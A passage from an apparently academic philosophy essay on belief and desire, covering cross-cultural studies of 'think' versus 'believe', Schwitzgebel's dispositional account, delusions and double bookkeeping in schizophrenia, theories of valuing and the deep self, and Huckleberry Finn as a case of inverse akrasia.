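In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) looked for the same pattern in five countries, using the closest equivalents of "think" and "believe" in Fante, Thai, Mandarin and Bislama. In the first study, 344 people completed 25 sentences, ten of them religious, by choosing one of the two words. In the second, 388 other people filled the gap however they liked. The third study, with 328 people, kept the claim the same and changed only the background. Kerry refuses aspirin because her medical school teaches that water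 cures headaches and aspirin doesn't. Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Participants were asked whether each of them "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

The table gives the regression coefficients. A coefficient of zero would mean people used "believe" equally often in both kinds of sentence, and higher coefficients mean they used it more often for religion.

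| Country | Choice of two words | Free choice of words | Same claim, different background |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ghana | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Thailand | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| All five | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Every result was statistically significant except Ghana's in the third study, where Vanuatu's was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). The effect seemed to appear in a small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the result from rural Ghana may be an accident of the experiment, or that people there, who talk about the supernatural all the time, are more matter-of-fact about it. The second possibility would support critics who think the theory fits some traditions better than others.

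Van Leeuwen and colleagues also rule out some simpler explanations. Christians in Ghana and Vanuatu used "believe" even more for their own religion, so people weren't using the word just to distance themselves from the claim. If the word signaled doubt, people might also have used it more for obscure facts, such as that bronze contains more copper than tin, but they didn't. This second check is indirect, because a person can be quite sure of an obscure fact.

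The third study matters most because it separates the word from the subject matter. But Kerry and Terry also reject aspirin for different reasons, one relying on a medical school and the other on a church, so "believe" might mark the source of a conviction instead of a different kind of attitude. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023) discuss the related idea that people disagree about the basis for belief as well as about what to believe. To test which difference people are tracking, researchers could describe a woman who learned a doctrine in church but relies on it everywhere and would drop it if the evidence went against it. If people say that she "thinks" it, they are responding to how the attitude works and not to where it came from.

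Alejandro Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Tania Lombrozo have argued from further experiments that people distinguish beliefs that serve to get the facts right from beliefs that serve other purposes, such as expressing loyalty to a group. This would tell us a good deal about how people understand each other. It would be weaker evidence about what goes on in a believer's mind, because people can distinguish two things that are really one. "The morning star" and "the evening star," for example, are both names for Venus. Word use is also a poor guide to how many people have each attitude, since "believes" may be the customary word for religion even when the believer is as matter-of-fact as Jennifer.

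### A second attitude or a half-held one?

Schwitzgebel thinks Van Leeuwen pays too little attention to weak belief. Van Leeuwen describes a member of the Vineyard Christian movement who got a shock from a coffeemaker. This person called the shock a demonic attack in religious settings, but also repaired the machine. Van Leeuwen takes this as a sign of two attitudes. Yet someone who was 75 percent confident that a demon caused the shock would still see a 25 percent chance of a fault, which is reason enough to repair the machine. People who pray for healing and also see a doctor may be hedging in the same way.

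Low confidence doesn't fully explain why some believers act on their religion only at certain times. Someone with a steady 75 percent confidence that God is watching should be fairly generous all day, rather than very generous for a few minutes, and should sound a little unsure in church. A believer who is completely convinced in church and indifferent everywhere else is more like Schwitzgebel's character Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power only in church.

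A stronger objection is that religious beliefs seem to conflict with factual beliefs in a way that imaginings do not. A man can imagine that the Earth is young while believing that it is old, and feel no need to reconcile the two. But Schwitzgebel expects that most people who say they believe in a young Earth will say that the scientists are wrong. They would seem to have little reason to do so if their religious and factual beliefs were separate attitudes. Van Leeuwen predicts that a creationist's denials of geology are further religious credences, which she forms because she feels that her identity is under attack. That could explain what she says to a geologist, but it is less clear that it could explain any discomfort she feels when she is alone, reading about fossils.

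Van Leeuwen's own example of a creationist has two possible interpretations. Marcus Ross earned a PhD in geoscience with a dissertation about marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago, while professing that the Earth was less than 10,000 years old. Van Leeuwen concludes that Ross's religious credence didn't govern his science. But Ross could have factually believed in a young Earth and adopted the standard dates only for his work, as an atheist might explain what a Bible passage implies without believing it. In that case, the attitude confined to one setting would be his acceptance of the standard dates. To decide between these interpretations, we would need to know which age he relied on outside both the laboratory and church.

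On a dispositional account, both diagnoses can be right in some cases. Antonio is an in-between believer in a higher power because he has only part of the stereotype for that belief, but he might have all of the stereotype for religious credence. An intellectualist, by contrast, would count his sincere conviction in church as belief and treat the rest of his week as a failure to live up to it. Whether we need a separate stereotype for religious credence depends on how often its parts occur together. Van Leeuwen expects attitudes to cluster around factual belief and religious credence, with some falling outside the clusters. Schwitzgebel suspects that they are spread out between the two, and that political and moral beliefs are too.

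Researchers could test this by measuring all four marks in the same people, both for religious doctrines and for secular beliefs they care about just as much. Results that fell into two clusters would favor Van Leeuwen, while a continuous spread would favor Schwitzgebel. The researchers would have to avoid seeming to question anyone's faith. Van Leeuwen points out that asking a believer about her religion puts her identity at stake, which activates the credence, much as opening a refrigerator to see whether its light is on turns the light on.

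Researchers could test whether forgetting explains the shopkeepers' behavior. They could briefly remind some people that God rewards generosity and others that gifts to charity are tax-deductible, then compare how much they give at a mosque and at a bank. If the reminder about God increased giving only at the mosque, while the one about taxes increased it in both places, forgetting couldn't explain the difference. If both reminders increased giving in both places, the shopkeepers probably had an ordinary belief that they had temporarily forgotten.

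## Do people with delusions believe what they say?

Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a kind of belief. The DSM-IV, an earlier edition of the American diagnostic manual, defines it as a false belief about the outside world that someone reaches by faulty inference and keeps despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. This definition has well-known problems. A man with a delusion that his wife is unfaithful may happen to be right, and many beliefs cannot be proved false, as the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre (2026) points out in *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*. Philosophers have mostly questioned whether delusions are beliefs, because many people with delusions behave as if those delusions were false.

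The standard example is *Capgras delusion*, in which a person says that a double has replaced someone close to them. One patient, known as DS, began saying this about his parents after a brain injury. He told his doctors that one man looked exactly like his father and was nice, but wasn't his father. People with this delusion typically go on living with the supposed impostor. They don't call the police or look for the missing relative, and many don't seem upset. Maura Tumulty's *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* (2011) cites two studies in which 30 percent of patients had friendly feelings toward the impostor. One man was grateful to his absent wife for arranging a substitute who was so nice.

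The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed that some people with schizophrenia profess a delusion but otherwise act largely as if it were false, which he called *double bookkeeping*. Patients who said they were kings, emperors or popes did ordinary chores, and those who said they were generals never tried to command anyone. *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* (Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen, 2021) describes a patient who says that the nurses are trying to poison him but gladly eats the food they bring. Another patient believed that the CIA had surrounded the hospital to kill him, but strolled out to buy ice cream.

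### How often do people act on delusions?

Other patients do act on their delusions, and a few become violent. One man took his father for a robot and cut off his head to look for the batteries. Hans Förstl and colleagues reviewed 260 cases of Capgras and similar delusions and found reports of violence in 18 percent. They don't say whether the delusion gave the patient a reason for the violence, so we can't assume all of these patients were acting on what they said.

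In 1993, Simon Wessely and colleagues tried to measure how often people act on their delusions. Of 79 patients, 40 percent said they had done nothing about their main delusion in the previous month. People who knew the patients reported that 77 percent had definitely or probably acted on some delusion, but only about half on their main one. The two groups often disagreed about what the patients had done. In a 2007 study by Daniel Freeman and colleagues, 96 of 100 people with delusions of persecution had done at least one thing in the past month to protect themselves, such as avoiding a place that seemed dangerous.

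These figures differ partly because the researchers asked different questions, but the content of the delusion probably matters too. Someone who thinks he has enemies can simply stay at home, whereas someone who thinks his wife is missing has to organize a search. Patients were also *more* likely to act on their delusions if they were less convinced of them and more willing to consider contrary evidence. Some may have been trying to find out whether the delusion was true.

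### How many excuses?

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs. In her view, many ordinary beliefs are irrational in the same ways, though often less extremely, and also fail to guide action. If we refused to call delusions beliefs for these reasons, we would have to stop calling many other things beliefs too.

In *Mad Belief?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) accepts that delusions and ordinary beliefs are irrational in similar ways. But this similarity doesn't show that delusions are full beliefs, because some of the ordinary cases may not be full beliefs either. If Juliet only partly believes that the races are equal, a patient's resemblance to her is a reason to think that he only partly believes his delusion.

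Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie use Schwitzgebel's own account to defend the view that delusions are beliefs. They argue that excusing conditions apply, because patients' unusual experiences and circumstances keep the usual effects of belief from showing. Suppose Victor has Capgras delusion. He recognizes his wife's face but doesn't feel the warmth that normally comes with it. Every time he looks at her, he seems to get new evidence that she is an impostor, which could explain why he dismisses what everyone tells him. Fear of ending up in a psychiatric hospital may keep him from calling the police. He may also have lost the motivation to do much of anything.

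Tumulty replies that Bayne and Pacherie don't distinguish between circumstances that hold a disposition back and circumstances that remove it. If you are planning a surprise party for a friend, you won't talk about it in front of her, but you are still disposed to talk about it when she leaves. But someone who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may no longer have any tendency to say what he thinks. If so, he lacks the disposition, even though the vow explains why.

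Victor's fear of the hospital could be a real excuse. But a man who thought his wife was in danger would normally risk a short stay there to save her, unless he expected to be the only person looking for her.

His lack of motivation is harder to classify. It might be like an empty fuel tank, which stops a car without changing anything else. But Tumulty cites research suggesting that people with schizophrenia sometimes lack motivation because they have trouble keeping in mind that something matters. If Victor can't keep in mind that his wife is in danger long enough to worry about her, he lacks part of what believing it involves.

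The disagreement is therefore largely about how many excuses we should allow. We could test some of them as we tested Joe's excuse for denying that he had beer, by seeing what happens when the supposed obstacle is gone. If fear is stopping Victor, he should look for his wife in ways no doctor would hear about, such as quietly phoning her sister. If he only lacks energy, he should start searching when his energy returns, provided he still has the delusion. If he does neither, the excuses look much weaker.

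We would also need excuses for what patients think and feel. In a study that Alec Buchanan and colleagues published in 1993, an interviewer pointed out to 79 patients something that seemed to contradict their delusion. Fifty-four ignored it, and 20 became either more or less convinced of the delusion. Only one explained it in a way that fitted the delusion, which is what Tumulty would expect a believer to do. People also ignore evidence against their ordinary beliefs, so the result is not decisive, but it is hard to see how fear or tiredness could excuse all 54.

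Bayne and Pacherie deny that feelings belong in the stereotype for a belief. Tumulty answers that if we take feelings out, reasoning and action will count for more, and many patients don't match the stereotype well in those respects either.

She adds that Schwitzgebel's account couldn't settle the debate in Bayne and Pacherie's favor. On that account, if Victor has only part of the stereotype, the best way to describe him depends on who is asking and why. A therapist might find it useful to say that he believes his wife is an impostor. If saying that he imagines it would be less misleading in another conversation, that would be the better description there.

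### Imagining and half-believing

The philosopher Gregory Currie thinks that people like Victor mistake imagining something for believing it. On this view, Victor imagines that his wife is an impostor, and his false belief is about his own mind rather than about her. This would explain why he shares a house with her so calmly, since imagining something doesn't usually lead people to call the police.

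Patients who attack the supposed impostor are harder for Currie to explain. He allows that a delusion can motivate people much as a belief does, but the more often it does so, the less reason we have to call it imagining. Andy Egan suggests that delusions are a mixture of imagination and belief, which he calls "bimagination". This fits the patients' mixed behavior better, but we would still need to know which effects of each attitude to expect in a particular patient.

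Schwitzgebel thinks that many delusions are in-between cases of belief. He starts with an extreme character, Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. She got this belief by watching a sunset. She says most pearls are black, and wouldn't suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewelry. The only effects of her supposed belief are that the left side of her body flushes when she is on the phone and she says "seventeen" when asked for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel concludes that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white, whatever state she is in.

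He thinks many people with delusions are somewhere between Daiyu and an ordinary believer. To find out whether Victor is one of them, we need to know how he lives.

### Is conviction enough?

In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Declan Smithies argues that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to feel convinced. On his view, belief doesn't depend on how someone lives. In his example, Karl feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse, but this conviction has no effect on the rest of his mind. He isn't anxious, and he has no urge to call the police. Smithies holds that Karl still believes it.

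Smithies's main argument is that Karl is clearly irrational. Karl feels sure of something with hardly any evidence for it, and he isn't moved to do anything about it. Both violate the standards of rationality that apply to beliefs. Someone who merely imagined an impostor would not be irrational for lacking evidence, so Smithies thinks Currie can't explain what is wrong with people like Karl unless he denies that they feel convinced at all.

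This is a good objection to Currie, but Schwitzgebel can reply that Karl's *judgment* is irrational, because people shouldn't judge things to be true without evidence, and that Karl is also irrational because the rest of him doesn't follow his judgment. Smithies thinks it is artificial to separate judgments from beliefs if the same standards apply to both. But a promise and the habit of keeping it are different things, even though some of the same standards apply to both.

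It is also unclear whether real patients feel convinced in the ordinary way. Noordhof argues in *Doxasticism and Delusion* that theories that define belief by how it feels don't help decide whether delusions are beliefs. Such theories would at least need good descriptions of what having a delusion is like.

### What patients describe

Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas collected such descriptions in Denmark for *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (2023). They interviewed 25 patients for one to four hours each. All but one had schizophrenia, and the other had a related disorder. Twenty-four of the 25 said they lived in two realities. Eighteen of these thought the second reality gave them access to a truer or deeper layer of the world, while the other six described it as a private world inside their heads.

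Most patients could tell the two realities apart. One, Case 8, had visions and heard voices but knew that other people couldn't see or hear them. Another saw that it made no sense for her frontal lobes to be made of starlight, but still felt deep down that they were. Patients usually didn't act on their psychotic experiences while they could keep the two realities separate, but during acute episodes they sometimes couldn't.

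The researchers conclude that asking patients whether their delusions are real is like asking someone with a toothache whether the pain is real. *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia* (2025) makes a similar comparison and adds that people with such delusions rarely look for evidence. If this is right, their certainty differs from Jennifer's certainty that Margaret Thatcher is alive, and Smithies would have to say whether both involve the same feeling of conviction.

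The researchers set out to ask about double reality, which may have encouraged patients to describe their lives in those terms. They also left out anyone who was acutely ill, under a forensic order or subject to coercive treatment, so they probably missed many of the people most likely to act on a delusion.

The findings may not apply to other diagnoses either. People with *delusional disorder* have lasting delusions but few of the other symptoms of schizophrenia. Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026), in *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, reviewed 46 classic cases and found double bookkeeping in only one. These patients work hard to fit the delusion to everything else they know. One jealous husband remembered hearing someone call his wife a *Blumenarrangement*, German for "flower arrangement", and took this as proof of her affair with a Mr. Blum.

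The early psychiatrists who described these cases already distinguished delusional disorder from schizophrenia, so they may have picked patients who showed the difference clearly. Still, the jealous husband fits the stereotype for belief much better than the man who eats the "poisoned" food, so we don't have to give the same answer about whether each man believes his delusion.

### What do other people say?

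Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, think philosophers have overcomplicated this question. In five online experiments, they asked laypeople about a man with a delusion. In most of the experiments, the man is Don, who says after a brain injury that his wife, Katherine, is an impostor.

In the first experiment, with 121 participants, at least 90 percent of each group said that Don believes or thinks this. It made no significant difference whether he went on eating and sleeping with Katherine or refused to.

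In the second, 202 people read that Don went on living with Katherine as before. Some read that he called her an impostor once, and others read that he did so every day. Everyone then rated their agreement with a statement about what he "thinks" or "believes", from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

| How often Don says it | Statement | "Thinks" | "Believes" |
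|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Once | Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| Every day | Katherine is an impostor | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Every day | Katherine is his wife | 0.68 | −0.35 |

Don's repeating the claim was enough for people to attribute the delusional belief to him, even though he treated Katherine as his wife. People also tended to agree that he thinks she is his wife. Another 55 people rated either both "thinks" statements or both "believes" statements, and the average ratings for the two "thinks" statements were again positive. Rose and colleagues conclude that people see Don as having contradictory attitudes, though the averages don't show how many individuals agreed with both statements.

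In a fourth experiment, 137 people chose between belief and imagination. Ninety percent said that Don "at least on some level thinks" Katherine is an impostor rather than just imagining it, but only 63 percent chose "actually believes" over "just imagines". In the last experiment, a man tells his boss that he is a spy. People took about as long to judge what he believes when he had a delusion as when he just loved mystery novels, so they don't seem to have been reluctant to attribute a belief to him.

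These results count against Currie's view as an account of how people ordinarily talk. They are weaker evidence against Schwitzgebel's view, because participants couldn't answer that Don partly believes his wife is an impostor, and those who say he thinks both things may be trying to describe a divided person. People also don't always judge what someone believes by what they say. In Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's survey, most people denied that Juliet believes what she says about athletes. One possible reason for the difference is that Juliet's opinion makes her look good, while Don has nothing to gain by calling his wife an impostor. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers might still have good reasons to use "belief" differently from everyone else.

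### Judging wishes and risk

Clinicians sometimes have to decide what to do before anyone has settled what a patient believes. Bortolotti objects that if delusions are in-between cases of belief, we can't easily say whether a patient acted intentionally, which complicates ethics and policy. Schwitzgebel replies that these questions really are complicated, and that a theory that makes them look simple is misleading.

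A clinician can't judge risk by how convinced a patient sounds, since patients who were less sure were more likely to act. It would be more useful to ask what the patient has done about the delusion lately, and to ask his family too, because the two accounts often differ. The diagnosis may also help. According to Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues, many people with schizophrenia don't act on their delusions because the delusions don't really concern the shared world, while people with delusional disorder look for proof of theirs in it. But a patient who has calmly kept two realities apart for years may lose that ability when he becomes more ill.

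Wishes raise a similar problem. If Victor says he doesn't want "that woman" to visit him, a doctor who took him at his word might keep away the person he most wants to see. The doctor could ask him whom he misses and watch how he behaves when she visits. If he relaxes and asks her to stay for lunch, that is some evidence he wants her company, even if he still calls her an impostor. If he is frightened, she should probably leave, even though she is his wife.

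A patient who refuses medication may also have reasons that don't depend on the delusion being true. None of the 25 patients in Stephensen and colleagues' study thought of schizophrenia as an illness like a bodily one, and several were afraid that drugs would take away their creativity. Psychiatrists have to let patients talk to learn about such reasons. The first psychiatrist one woman in the study saw only went through a questionnaire with her, and she didn't tell anyone about her psychotic experiences until she returned to psychiatric care seven years later.

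## What does a person value when their dispositions split?

Victor's doctor has to find out what he wants as well as what he believes, and Schwitzgebel thinks we can approach both questions the same way, because wanting and valuing have dispositional stereotypes too. For example, a woman who values her marriage works through disagreements without resenting the time it takes, doesn't seriously consider an affair, and is willing to compromise her career. She would be alarmed if her husband seemed to be losing interest. She would also say that she values the marriage, but if her husband complains that she doesn't value it enough, he probably isn't complaining about what she says.

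### Wanting as a pattern

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, sorts the dispositions that make up a desire into the same three kinds as for belief. Suppose a father wants his daughter to do well at school:

- His *behavioral* dispositions include encouraging her, providing what she needs, and not interfering with her homework.
- His *phenomenal* dispositions include feeling good when she succeeds and anxious when she doesn't seem to be working.
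- His *cognitive* dispositions include making plans for her education and rejecting desires that conflict with it, such as a desire for her to drop out and work in fashion.

He won't encourage her to do her homework while the house is on fire, but the fire excuses him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire counts only dispositions to act. On that theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and pleasant thoughts about tea just often accompany the desire. Timothy Schroeder objects that "messy" theories like Schwitzgebel's neglect what we can learn from science about why the dispositions occur together. Schwitzgebel replies that neither brain imaging nor psychology has yet given us better categories for what we care about when we say what someone wants.

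A desire can last for years or for a few minutes. Someone who wants a beer right now is disposed to go to the fridge, would be disappointed to find it empty, and plans to get up at the next commercial break. These dispositions vanish once he has the beer. He may also feel a craving, but Schwitzgebel regards the feeling as a sign of the desire or one manifestation of it. A person who had the craving without the other dispositions would have only what Schwitzgebel calls a *wraith* of a desire.

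Someone can also partly have an attitude for a long time. Alfred owes his job as a regional manager partly to Bertie, an older colleague who had to retire early after some embarrassing indiscretions. Alfred sincerely tells his spouse that he is grateful. He tends to feel grateful when Bertie turns up looking rumpled and insecure, and resentful when Bertie looks sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful.

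### The dieter and the cake

A man on a diet is looking at a chocolate cake. He has an urge to reach out and eat it. He also looks away, tells others that he won't have any, and sincerely tells himself that he wants to refrain.

Schwitzgebel suggests that a man tempted by cake is in between wanting to eat it and not wanting to. If he gives in, his short-term dispositions were probably dominant. As soon as he has eaten it, most of those dispositions disappear, and his long-term ones leave him with regret.

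We could also say that the dieter has two conflicting desires. This describes him better than "she believes both" described Juliet, because her two beliefs would contradict each other, while he can consistently want the taste of cake and want to lose weight, even though he can't satisfy both desires with this cake. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, complains that philosophers have overlooked the possibility of conflicting behavioral dispositions. If the dieter is disposed both to take the cake and to leave it, each disposition might belong to a complete desire.

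Whether a dieter who craves cake has two full desires depends on what we accept as an excuse for not acting on a desire. If his diet is an excuse, he fully wants the cake and only the diet is stopping him. But his craving could be an excuse too, so he could fully want to refrain even if he eats the cake. If we accept both excuses, he has two full desires. If we accept neither, anyone who has to choose between two attractive things becomes an in-between case, which seems to include far too many people.

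A better test is how far the deviation spreads, as with Joe and his beer. Suppose the man's doctor tells him he no longer needs to lose weight. If he happily eats cake that afternoon, only the diet was holding him back. If he still feels uneasy about every slice, his reluctance is part of a wider pattern, and it is more reasonable to call him in between.

### Ethan's truck

Schwitzgebel once met a neighbor he calls Ethan, a nineteen-year-old who owned an expensive new pickup truck. Ethan said he had to go to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year school. Schwitzgebel didn't ask him whether the truck or a four-year school mattered more to him, but he asks us to suppose that Ethan generally lived as though the truck did.

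We could say that Ethan *wants* the truck more than the education, that he *values* it more, or that he *believes* it is more important. Philosophers usually treat these as very different states, because beliefs are supposed to represent how things are and desires are supposed to move us to change them. Schwitzgebel thinks almost the same dispositions make all three descriptions true. He compares wanting and valuing to being brave and being courageous, which are hardly separate states. "Wanting" suggests a more visceral attraction and "valuing" a more lasting, intellectual one, so it would be odd to say that the dieter values eating the cake.

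The three descriptions all fit Ethan because he has no inner conflict. They are less likely to all fit an addict who goes out at midnight to buy a drug that he thinks is ruining his life. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, write that an addict's desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own", though they think that addicts may have some control over whether they act on it.

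Animal experiments suggest that wanting can separate from liking. Philosophy News' *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* describes rats given increasing doses of amphetamine and tested weeks after the last dose. The drug had a lasting effect on how strongly cues for a sugar reward motivated them, but their faces and mouth movements gave no sign that they liked the sugar more than before.

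If an addict is like these rats, he seeks the drug without enjoying it much, so he doesn't fully fit the stereotype for wanting it. But most people would say he wants it badly, and a theory that counts only dispositions to act gives that answer immediately. Schwitzgebel could reply that the addict still has many of the relevant feelings, such as craving and panic when he runs out.

The addict's low opinion of his habit is a bigger problem for the claim that wanting and valuing overlap. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson describes two more people who want something without valuing it at all. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Schwitzgebel might call these brief urges wraiths, but he can't say this about a craving that someone has organized their life around for years.

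People can also think one outcome better and want another. A father might think it would be better for rescuers to save two strangers than his daughter, and still want them to save her. Schwitzgebel responds that "better" has a personal sense as well as an impartial one. This may be right about the father, but the addict doesn't seem to think that taking the drug is better in any sense. Wanting and valuing overlap in most people, as Schwitzgebel says, but the addict has many of the dispositions central to wanting the drug and few of those central to valuing it.

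### Which desires are the person's own?

Some philosophers would say the addict's craving isn't really his. They look for a *deep self*, the part of a person's psychology whose attitudes count as the person's own. Most are trying to explain freedom or responsibility, but their theories also suggest ways to decide what a divided person values.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt compares three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to revive his desire for the drug if it began to fade. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing and unwilling addicts both have a *second-order volition*: they want a particular desire to move them to act. According to Frankfurt, the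 willing addict's craving is his own because he wants it to move him, while the unwilling addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug.

Watson asks why a second-order volition should have this authority. It is just another desire, so it may only add another competitor to the conflict. The addict might not care whether it wins, and if we appeal to a third-order desire to settle that, the same question arises again. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress, and says that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with one of his desires, after which no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, because ceasing to ask whether he wants a second-order desire to win doesn't by itself give that desire any special connection to the person.

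Watson also thinks that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. For him, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with the person's factual beliefs, these values produce judgments about what to do, all things considered. People act freely to the extent that the considerations behind these judgments also move them to act.

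Suppose the dieter gives the pleasure of the cake a value of 3 and the benefit of skipping it a value of 10. He values the diet more, but he still loses something by skipping the cake. Watson contrasts someone who sees value in sex but chooses celibacy because he values it more with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work. The second man would give sex a value of zero, and he doesn't think he is giving up anything.

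Watson's test relies on what a person judges in a cool moment, so a craving that briefly convinces the dieter that the cake is worth it doesn't settle what he values. But a person may reach different judgments in different cool moments. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, self-narrative, and akrasia*, imagines someone who thinks at work that he should put his career first and at home that he should put his family first. We can describe him as having a "work self" and a "family self", and Watson's test doesn't determine which self's judgment counts.

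The first volume of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* argues that Watson has only moved Frankfurt's regress, because we need some reason to think we can evaluate ourselves correctly before we give our evaluations priority over our desires. Watson explains that we can't reject all of our values at once because we would have to reject them from the standpoint of some other value. This shows that a person needs some evaluations, but not that these evaluations should always override what he loves or fears.

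David Lewis proposes a simpler account in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), on which valuing something is desiring to desire it. The dieter wishes he wanted to skip dessert, so he values skipping it. But he may not want to lose his taste for cake, just as most of us wouldn't want to replace our meals and our hunger with tasteless capsules. If so, he desires to desire cake, so he values it too. Frankfurt's paper also suggests a counterexample. A man who is curious about addiction may want to experience a desire for heroin without wanting to act on it, and he doesn't seem to value heroin. Lewis could answer that valuing heroin requires wanting the desire for its own sake, whereas this man wants it to satisfy his curiosity.

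Michael Bratman looks instead to people's lasting policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons when they decide what to do. Someone on a diet, for example, may have a policy of not treating his craving for sweets as a reason to eat them. Policies have a better claim to authority than a passing second-order desire because they connect what a person does today with what he plans for next year. They could also help settle what Sebo's divided worker values, if he has a policy about when work comes first. But people hardly follow some of their policies, so Bratman needs to say how far a policy must guide someone before it counts as that person's own.

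Frankfurt and Watson both allow for conflicts that no deep self settles. Frankfurt accepts that people can have unresolved conflicts among their second-order desires. Watson suspects that someone whose standpoints are divided enough has no standpoint at all. Both philosophers therefore come close to Schwitzgebel's view that there is no plain answer to what such people value.

### Huckleberry Finn

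On all these theories, the dieter can count as valuing his diet. Huckleberry Finn, the hero of Mark Twain's 1884 novel, is a harder case. Finn is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Finn grew up believing that slaves are property, and his conscience tells him to report Jim. He sets off in a canoe to do it, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't bring himself to betray Jim. He leads them to believe that the man on the raft is his father and has smallpox, so they keep away. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

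The philosopher Nomy Arpaly calls this *inverse akrasia*, from the Greek term for weakness of will. Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue* explains that Finn acts well despite judging badly, and that most of us think he deserves praise.

If Finn's deep self consisted of his moral judgments, his helping Jim would seem to come from outside it. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) therefore propose in *Praise, blame and the whole self* that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action fit into the whole personality. A desire fits well if it is deep and doesn't conflict with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. Finn can be praiseworthy for helping Jim if his concern for Jim fits well, whether or not he approves of it.

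Chandra Sripada reaches a similar verdict by identifying the deep self with what a person cares about. In his account, caring about something includes being motivated to promote it for its own sake and having emotions that depend on how it fares. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses theories on which a person's cares reveal who he is even if he has never endorsed or noticed them. Such theories are much closer to Schwitzgebel's account than Frankfurt's or Watson's are, because we find out what Finn cares about from how he acts and feels.

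Watson might try to reach the same verdict by arguing that Finn's conscience is only a product of his upbringing. Watson points out that someone raised to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty about it without valuing the permanence of marriage. But this person no longer sees any justification for staying married, whereas Finn still judges that he ought to turn Jim in. Finn's judgment also influences what he does, since he gets as far as setting out in the canoe.

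Frankfurt can more easily allow that Finn values helping Jim, because he says that second-order volitions need not be moral. Later in the novel, Finn writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, remembers Jim's kindness, and tears the letter up. He decides to help Jim even if it means going to hell. We could take this as a decision about which desire he wants to be moved by, although he still thinks helping Jim is wicked. Bratman could say that Finn has adopted a lasting commitment to Jim.

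On a dispositional account, it isn't even clear that Finn believes he should turn Jim in. *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* applies such an account to moral beliefs in general. If being moved to act is part of the stereotype for a moral belief, Finn lacks an important part of it, so he is in between believing and not believing that he should turn Jim in, even though he sincerely judges that he should.

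Others doubt that Finn shows weakness of will. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* argues that he displays a *moral incapacity*, meaning that his moral identity makes him unable to betray Jim. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons philosophers have drawn from it, especially once we consider its final part. There, Finn goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate and needless schemes for freeing Jim, which keep him locked up for longer. Someone who fully valued Jim's freedom would have objected more.

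### The two cases together

Most readers want to say that the dieter values keeping to his diet and that Finn values helping Jim. The table shows what each theory implies about the moment when the dieter sees the cake and the moment when Finn meets the two men.

| What shows a person's values | The dieter values | Finn values |
|---|---|---|
| Which desire he wants to be moved by | The diet | Turning Jim in, unless he already wants his loyalty to win |
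| What he judges best in a cool moment | The diet | Turning Jim in |
| What he desires to desire | The diet, and perhaps the cake too | Probably turning Jim in |
| His lasting policies | The diet, if he mostly follows it | Unclear |
| What he cares about | The diet, if he cares more about his health than about food | Helping Jim, if he cares more about Jim than about being good |
| What is best integrated into his personality | The diet, if it fits his other deep attitudes | Helping Jim, if his friendship is deeper than his upbringing |
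| His overall pattern of dispositions | In between | In between, but closer to helping Jim |

No theory gives both of the answers we want without a further assumption. Sripada's theory and the whole self theory come closest, because they need to assume only ordinary facts about what matters most to each person. We could check these facts by looking at how the person feels, what they give up and what they return to over the years. Watson would have to explain away Finn's sincere judgment.

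But suppose the dieter started his diet last week because his colleagues were all on one, and he has loved baking with his family since childhood. The theories that favor Finn's friendship would imply that the dieter values the cake more than the diet. That seems right, so we can't assume a person's resolutions express his values just because they sound sensible.

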